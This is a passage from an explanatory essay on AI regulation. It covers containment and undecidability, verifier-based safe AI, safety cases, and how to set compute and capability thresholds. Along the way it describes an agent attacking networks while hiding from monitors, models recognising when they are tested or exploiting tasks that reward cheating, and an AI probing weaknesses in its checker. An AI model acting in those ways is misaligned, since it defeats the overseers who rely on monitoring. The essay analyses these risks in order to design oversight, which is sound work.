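The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but people can still prove facts about particular programs. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of "busy beavers", very simple imaginary machines that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No general method can identify them all. When the article appeared, the record machine with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and mathematicians could not determine whether about 40 others ever stopped. In 2024 an online group settled every five-state case and proved that the record could not be beaten. Six-state machines are much harder, and one of them runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

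The result also depends on how containment is defined. Alfonseca and colleagues require a control strategy to stop a superintelligence from acting when its actions would harm people and to let it act otherwise. The second requirement makes such a strategy impossible. Blocking every action would stop the harmful ones without any need for prediction, but it would also make the machine useless.

A more useful guard would approve the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest. It could, for example, reject any program that contains an instruction to harm people. It would then reject HaltHarm even if T ran forever and the program never reached that instruction. That would be a false alarm, but the guard would never approve a harmful program. Programmers already use tools like this. Many programming languages block code that fails certain automatic checks, including some code that would have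 worked.

Harmful instructions in real programs aren't labelled, and an action such as sending an email can be harmless or part of an attack. Developers therefore have to restrict what a program can do before anyone can prove much about it. Alfonseca and colleagues note that engineers already use formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its requirements) for restricted programs such as train scheduling. They think these restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and climate change. They may be right, but this is a judgement about usefulness and doesn't follow from the theorem. A government could still allow only restricted systems and accept that they would be less useful.

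Today's language models avoid Turing's problem in one respect. A model uses a limited number of operations to write each token, and a company can limit how many steps an agent takes, so the program always finishes. But nobody can check every case, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

Undecidability applies to ordinary software too, and Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people use their phones every day without proof that the phones are safe. The theorem alone therefore can't show that superintelligence is unusually dangerous. A better reason to worry is that an advanced AI might look for weaknesses in the program that checks it, which a phone app doesn't do.

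### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to build AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A safety specification states what must not happen, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier either proves that the system meets the specification in the modelled world or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

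Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump. The specification is that the patient's blood sugar must stay at 4 millimoles per litre or higher. In the world model, each unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by between 1 and 3. If the patient's level is 10, the largest dose the verifier can approve is

(10 − 4) ÷ 3 = 2 units

The rule assumes the strongest possible reaction, so it is stricter than necessary for a patient whose blood sugar falls by only 1 per unit, who could safely take 6 units. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of caution, where feasible, when an action's effects are uncertain.

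A few lines of ordinary code can block any dose above the limit, and engineers can check those lines thoroughly without understanding the neural network that proposes the doses. This is far easier than proving something useful about billions of weights.

The main objection is that the specification and the world model contain most of the difficulty. If the patient has just been for a long run, each unit might lower their blood sugar by 4. Two units would then take it from 10 to 2, which is dangerously low, even though the verifier made no mistake. More generally, let p be the proven limit on the chance of harm and m the chance that the world model is wrong in some way that matters. Then

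chance of harm ≤ p + m

If p is one in a million but m is 1%, the guarantee only limits the risk to about 1%. Estimating m takes judgement, because the verifier can't check the world model against facts the model leaves out.

The specification is also much harder to write for a chatbot than for a pump. To enforce a rule against helping with biological weapons, the verifier would need a model of each user's knowledge, equipment and plans. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification, but they say it only needs to describe as much of the world as the specification and the setting require. Supporters can add that outside experts can read and criticise a specification, which they can't do with a list of weights. That makes the approach promising for pumps, trains and power stations, but no one has a world model good enough to apply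 it to a general agent on the internet.

### The same model in different settings

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write about exaggerated claims for AI, think it is a mistake to look for the line in the model. In their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that, with a few exceptions, people can't ask whether a model is safe without specifying the setting in which it is used.

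Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a harmful link and tricks them into opening it. The email might only remind an employee about a deadline. The danger is in the web page behind the link, which the model can't access. A developer could prevent its model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write all emails, so they recommend relying on email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. A company that runs a model can also look for suspicious patterns across an account's hundreds of requests, which is easier than judging each request on its own.

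They make a similar point about disinformation. Research they cite found that true but misleading posts increased reluctance to get vaccinated 50 times as much as false posts did. Even if a model never wrote anything false, someone could use it to summarise a real news story and then add misleading context.

Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful in any setting. They first included intimate images made without consent, then corrected themselves because the model can't determine whether the person pictured consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway, which prevents some harmless uses, but the loss is far smaller than it would be if they blocked all emails.

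Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that safeguards sometimes make sense in the model and sometimes in the system or the setting, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. This is clearly right for models whose weights anyone can download. A hospital might use its copy safely, but a criminal can use another copy in a more dangerous setting. The developer has to consider the most dangerous likely setting, and that depends much more on what the model can do.

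Some abilities are dangerous in almost any setting. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for a model rated High. For one rated Critical, it also requires them during development, when the model has no customers. The July attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test environment, is good evidence for this approach. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best when people control the setting, as they do with a model that only writes emails. It is weaker for an agent that can break into other computers, because that agent can change its own setting.

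Even then, the setting matters, since an agent does less damage to well-protected targets. A sensible line would therefore apply to a model together with its safeguards and access, which can change after the model is finished.

### Making the developer prove its case

Safety cases, the structured arguments that Aguirre would require for his higher tiers, are designed to assess the whole combination. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, specify that each safety case applies to a given context, and note that other safety-critical industries have long used them. Safety cases replace the question of whether a model is on the dangerous side of a line with the question of whether its developer has shown that it is safe enough in that context.

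Like OpenAI's "cannot rule out" test, this puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to wait when the evidence is unclear. The regulator can then act even on borderline cases and unpredictable programs, because it can reject whatever the developer fails to justify.

A company might make the following case for letting its engineers use a new coding agent.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | There is less than a 2% chance that the agent will attack an outside computer |
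| Scope | This version of the agent, used only by staff on the company's network for six months |
| Argument | The agent rarely attempts an attack, the network blocks most attempts, and monitors stop most of the rest |
| Evidence | Tests of the agent's behaviour, the network's security and the monitors |

Suppose the evidence suggests that the agent will make 100 attempts in six months, that 1% will get through the network's defences, and that monitors will miss 1% of those. The chance of at least one successful attack is then 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.01)¹⁰⁰, or about 1%, which supports the claim.

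But an agent skilled enough to get through the network's defences may also be good at hiding. If the monitors miss half of the attempts that get through, the chance of a successful attack rises to about 39%. The company might never discover this if it tested the monitors only on attempts the network had blocked. *Safety Cases Explained*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, says that sketching a safety case can reveal gaps and assumptions like this one.

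On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that call for a safety case before frontier reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines are organised around alignment, containment and monitoring. Under them, developers should check training data for tasks that reward cheating, have models attack the test environment to find its weaknesses, and keep records that agents can't alter. They should also measure how often a model recognises that it's being tested, and stop if this passes a set level. The guidelines don't cover the use of finished models, inside or outside the company.

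Several senior managers, including the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any of them could stop the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A run would also pause automatically if nobody responded to a serious alert in time. OpenAI had already put the burden of proof on its staff for individual alerts. They should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

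Giving several people a veto stops more dangerous runs, but also more safe ones. If each of three managers independently rejects 10% of safe runs, together they will stop about 27% (1 − 0.9³). If each approves 40% of dangerous runs, only 6.4% will get past all three (0.4³). But the managers work for the same company and see the same evidence, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

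OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced them, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions.

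In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz praises the September plan but doubts that even the whole plan would be enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, since the worst risk may not be on it. He would treat any attempt at serious misbehaviour as an incident, even if the safeguards stopped it, and would give the board and technical staff vetoes too.

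A safety case, like any standard, leaves much to the judgement of the people who apply it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Somebody also has to decide what evidence is good enough and how much a model can change before it needs a new safety case.

Those people can be too ready to believe that a system is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. It had a safety case, but the official inquiry found that the people responsible had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades. AI companies have another reason to conclude that a system is safe, since a delay can lose them customers. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch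 reports quits* reports that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in October 2026 that rules would not be enough unless AI companies became as careful as nuclear plants.

Independent reviewers would help, especially if they first agreed on what to look for. OpenAI has called for international standards that define high-quality evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

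A law would also have to specify which systems need a safety case, since nobody could review one for every spam filter. OpenAI has proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the limit would be based on perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A score of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

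OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Two models could have the same perplexity even if only one had learned through reinforcement learning to break into networks. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because the scores come from its internal code.

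## Choosing and combining inexact limits

Lawmakers who can't draw an exact line still have to decide which mistakes they would rather make. In the table of ten imagined systems, four compute limits each misclassify four systems. The highest, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, causes one false alarm and three misses, while the lowest, 10²³ FLOP, causes four false alarms and no misses. The four limits are equally good if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the highest limit does as much harm as 301 false alarms and the lowest as much as four.

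### When to restrict a system

The same comparison works for a single system when nobody is sure whether it is dangerous. Let p be the probability that it is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Restricting the system is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of restricting it is (1 − p) × F. Leaving it alone is a mistake only if it is dangerous, so the expected cost of that is p × M. Restricting it is better on average when

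p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If allowing a harmful system is as bad as restricting a harmless one, a regulator should restrict any system with more than a 50% chance of being harmful. If allowing a harmful system is 100 times as bad, the cut-off falls to 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%, so the regulator should restrict even a system that is 98% likely to be harmless.

Engineers use this formula when a program has to sort cases and one kind of error is worse than the other. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits the reasoning to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. Doctors have an equivalent formula, which compares the benefit of treating a sick patient with the harm of treating a healthy one. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces it to Pauker and Kassirer. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate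 action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

F and M depend on the restriction as well as the system. Suppose a dangerous model would do $10 billion of damage. A ban would prevent all of it but would cost the developer of a harmless model $1 billion, so the cut-off for a ban is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. A reporting duty would cost the developer $100,000. If the early warning prevents 1% of the damage, or $100 million, the cut-off for reporting is about 0.1%. So the government should require the developer of a model with a 2% chance of being dangerous to report it, but shouldn't ban the model.

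The losses also depend on whose interests are counted. A country that restricts its own developers might give up the chance to dominate its rivals, which adds to F. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can still serve countries' own interests if an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm them more than they expect to benefit from supremacy.

### When a miss could mean extinction

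If a miss could kill everyone, the cut-off is close to zero. Suppose a false alarm costs $100 million and lawmakers value each of 8 billion lives at only $1 million. M is then $8 × 10¹⁵, and the cut-off is about one in 80 million. Lawmakers could exempt a weather model only if they thought it was less likely than that to cause extinction, so they would exempt almost nothing. This is why Yudkowsky is ready to drop his exemption for biology.

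One problem is that nobody can estimate a probability as small as one in 80 million. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a model answers 520 test prompts without doing anything harmful, testers can be 95% confident only that it gives harmful answers to fewer than about one prompt in 174. That limit is far higher than one in 80 million, and it applies to harmful answers, which testers can count, whereas there is no record of extinctions to count. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* calls any numerical estimate of the best level of AI risk to accept "very speculative".

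The formula also gives a different answer if the lost benefits are very large. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day and a safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Each person would then lose 1,360 years if a safe superintelligence were permanently banned (F) and 40 years if a deadly one were built (M). The cut-off is 1,360 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%, which matches Bostrom's own result. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the cut-off is 20 ÷ 60, or about 33%.

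These figures compare building superintelligence now with never building it. A delay would lose far fewer expected years of life than a permanent ban. Suppose each person has a 2.5% chance of dying in any year, and one more year of work would make an otherwise deadly superintelligence safe. Waiting would give each person about 1 + 0.975 × 1,400 = 1,366 expected years of life. Building it now would give (1 − p) × 1,400, where p is the chance that it kills everyone, so waiting is better if p is above about 2.4%. Bostrom also considers delays and finds that when the risk is high, waiting is often best, though usually for less than ten years.

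In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. He stresses in the forum version that other important factors must be considered before choosing the best timeline. If future generations count, the loss from extinction is far greater than 40 years of life per living person, while a short delay does those generations very little harm. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for speeding up AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

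A third difficulty is that very small probabilities can dominate the sum. With M at $8 × 10¹⁵, a one-in-a-billion chance that a spam filter leads to extinction has an expected cost of $8 million, which may be more than the filter is worth. At one in a trillion, the expected cost is only $8,000. A regulator could not determine from evidence which probability is right. Someone could also claim a one-in-a-billion chance that the filter's developer will one day prevent extinction, and the two guesses would cancel out.

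This is a good reason to ignore dangers for which nobody has evidence or a plausible explanation. It is a much weaker objection to restricting the most advanced systems, because supporters of restrictions usually think the risk is far from tiny. Scher and colleagues cite experts who put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%.

### Screening 200 models

A regulator can't test every model thoroughly, but it can use a simple test to decide which ones to examine. Suppose there are 200 large models, which is within the range that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Suppose also that five are dangerous, and that the simple test flags four of these and 20 of the 195 harmless ones. Experts then examine the 24 flagged models.

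If the cheap test costs $10,000 per model and the expert test costs $1 million, the two stages cost $2 million + $24 million = $26 million. Giving all 200 models the expert test would cost $200 million, so screening them first saves $174 million, or 87%. But the experts never examine the fifth dangerous model, so even a perfect expert test would not catch it. If that model does more than $174 million of damage, it would have been cheaper to give every model the expert test.

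The expert test can also miss dangerous models. If it correctly flags 90% of the dangerous models it examines, the two stages together will catch 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of dangerous models, or 3.6 of the five on average.

The cut-off formula shows when the screen is good enough to exempt the models it doesn't flag. Before any testing, each model has a 2.5% chance of being dangerous (5 in 200). If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is about 1%, so the regulator would have to restrict all 200. After the screen, the chance is about 17% for a flagged model (4 in 24) and 0.57% for an unflagged one (1 in 176), so the regulator can exempt the 176 unflagged models. But if a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the cut-off is about 0.1%, and even the unflagged models are too risky to exempt based on the screen alone.

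In that case the regulator needs a more sensitive first test. Suppose a stricter version flags all five dangerous models and 80 harmless ones. The two stages would then cost $87 million, which is $61 million more than before but still less than half the cost of testing everything. The regulator could also keep the original first test and give the expert test to some unflagged models chosen at random. Testing 18 of the 176 would cost $18 million and have about a 10% chance of finding the missed dangerous model.

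### The California report

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of experts how the state should govern advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), their response, published in June 2025, compares four kinds of threshold that lawmakers could use, without supporting or opposing any particular bill. The table summarises the four kinds.

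| What the threshold measures | Example | When the result is known | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Before training | Can spare small companies | Misses small companies with powerful models and catches large ones that only dabble in AI |
| The cost of development | Training compute | Roughly, before training | Cheap to estimate, and outsiders may be able to check it | Says little about risk and needs frequent updates |
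| The model | Score on a hacking test | After training | Close to the danger, and outsiders can repeat the test | People disagree about which tests to trust |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Reflects how many people depend on the model | Developers may not know it, especially for downloadable models |

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from the purpose of the law. For example, a law meant to protect start-ups can use company size, but one meant to prevent misuse should depend on what a company's models can do. Lawmakers then have to consider when they can measure the quantity they choose, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Bommasani and colleagues also warn that a policy may have little effect if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them, citing an earlier AI policy in New York that allowed this.

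They advise against using general measures of company size, because a fairly small company such as DeepSeek can build a very influential model. California's SB 53, passed later that year, nevertheless includes a revenue test, so a company with low revenue avoids the law's heavier duties even if its model is powerful.

The report says lawmakers shouldn't use training compute alone. If they use it at all, it may work best as a cheap initial filter to pick out developers for closer scrutiny. Heim and Koessler also give it this role. Compute would be the cheap test in the example of 200 models, so using it this way doesn't help with the dangerous model that the test misses.

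Bommasani and colleagues also recommend requiring developers to report harmful incidents after release and letting users report them voluntarily. These reports could reveal a risky model that the compute limit missed, though only after it had caused harm. They also note that the EU has a scientific panel that can alert officials to risky models below the limit. They want lawmakers to be able to replace compute with another measure, as well as change the limit, in case compute stops being useful even as a filter.

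### Bands, presumptions and margins

Lawmakers can also draft an inexact limit in ways that make it less harmful. For example, they can add a monitored band below the prohibited level, as MIRI's draft treaty does. *Taking control* (2023) similarly proposed a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, a regulated band below it and no new restrictions on smaller models. Some proposals have more levels. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one, by Bilge, in which only a joint international laboratory could build models above 10²³ FLOP and nobody could build one above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

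A band is useful because a model just below a ban is almost as likely to be dangerous as one just above it. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes the same arrangement in medicine, where doctors do nothing if a disease is unlikely enough, treat it without further tests if it is likely enough, and order tests in between. A band also lets officials see when developers start stopping just short of the ban. A mistake at the band's lower edge matters less than one at the ban, because the developer only gains or loses some supervision.

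A limit can also create a presumption that the developer can rebut, as in the EU's AI Act. The limit then determines who has the burden of proof, but doesn't settle whether the model is dangerous. In the example of 200 models, the regulator could presume that all 24 flagged models are dangerous and let their developers show otherwise.

The cut-off formula gives an idea of how much evidence to require. Among the flagged models, the odds of danger are 4 to 20, or 1 to 5. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the odds have to fall to 1 to 100, so the developer needs evidence that is 20 times as likely to come from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. A test that harmless models always pass would be enough if a dangerous model had at most a 5% chance of passing it.

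Whether a developer can meet that standard depends on how often a dangerous model gives harmful answers. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts are enough if the model does so once in 100 prompts, but 29,956 are needed if it does so once in 10,000. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Kaur's calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but many test sets contain groups of similar prompts, which makes a result with no harmful answers less informative.

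Skilled testers can provide the same evidence with far fewer attempts. Suppose a team of experts gets harmful help from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones (Kaur's illustrative figures). If the team fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. If a second, independent team also fails, the total increase is 81-fold, which is more than the developer needs. This works only if someone has measured how often the experts succeed against models known to be dangerous, and if the model doesn't hide its abilities from them.

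Rebuttals also create a new way to miss a dangerous model. Suppose rebuttals succeed for 15 of the 20 harmless models, which lowers the total loss by 15F. If officials have a 10% chance of wrongly accepting a rebuttal for each of the four dangerous models, that adds 0.4 misses on average and raises the loss by 40F. In this example, the right to rebut is worth having only if that chance is below 3.75%. A presumption doesn't cover models below the limit, so the EU also lets officials designate them.

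The third device is a safety margin for expected progress. Suppose experts think models become dangerous at 10²⁵ FLOP with today's methods, and that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. If officials can revise the limit only every two years, they should set it at 10²⁵ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁴. If they can revise it every year, 3.3 × 10²⁴ is low enough. More frequent revision therefore allows a smaller margin and fewer false alarms.

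Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP includes such a margin. It also has to allow for their not knowing where the danger begins, and the size of that allowance can't be calculated with a formula. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise calls a limit below today's most advanced models the most cautious choice, but warns that it may create unnecessary burdens.

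Capability tests need margins too. A sample safety framework from METR (2025) calls for evaluations with "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't specify their size. If a model's score rises by five points a month during training and its developer needs three months to install safeguards, the developer should start work on them when the score is 15 points below the dangerous level.

### One rule for three systems

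A law could combine all of these devices:

1. Developers must report any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and run short automatic tests of its hacking and weapons abilities.
2. Officials presume that a model is dangerous if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP or if it scores within 15 points of the dangerous level on those tests. Its developer can't release it until independent experts have tested it and found it safe enough.
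3. Officials can order the expert tests for a smaller model if they have evidence that it is dangerous.
4. Both compute limits fall by a factor of three each year.

The table applies this rule to three of the ten imagined systems, all of which a simple limit of 10²⁵ FLOP gets wrong.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Simple limit | Combined rule | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless translation model | 4 × 10²⁵ | False alarm | Experts test it and allow its release | Cost of the tests and a delay |
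| Model that designs viruses | 2 × 10²⁴ | Miss | Automatic tests flag it and experts confirm the danger | None, if the automatic tests suit the model |
| Small model distilled from a hacking agent | 5 × 10²³ | Miss | No report and no tests | Miss |

The translation model still triggers a false alarm, but its developer only has to pay for expert tests and wait for the results, instead of losing the product.

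The result for the virus designer depends on the automatic tests. If they consist of written questions about biology, a model that reads and writes only DNA will fail them all and look harmless. The law would need a separate test for such models, or a lower compute limit above which they are presumed dangerous.

The law would still miss the distilled model because it is below both limits. Officials could order tests under the third provision, but only if someone told them about the model. The law could also follow Aguirre and count the compute used to train the larger model toward the distilled model's total, which would put it far above the upper limit. That would work for developers who disclose where their training data came from, but not for those who secretly collect the hacking agent's answers through an ordinary customer account.

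Lowering the limits each year doesn't catch such models either. After a year the reporting limit would be 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, but by then a developer could train an equally capable model with about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

Lawmakers could instead set the reporting limit at 10²³ FLOP, which would cover both the distilled model and the harmless medical image reader. If this brought in 5,000 more models and automatic tests cost $10,000 per model, developers would pay $50 million. That would be worthwhile if it prevented one attack that did $100 million of damage. The developer could still avoid testing by distilling an even smaller model, though that model would probably be worse at hacking.
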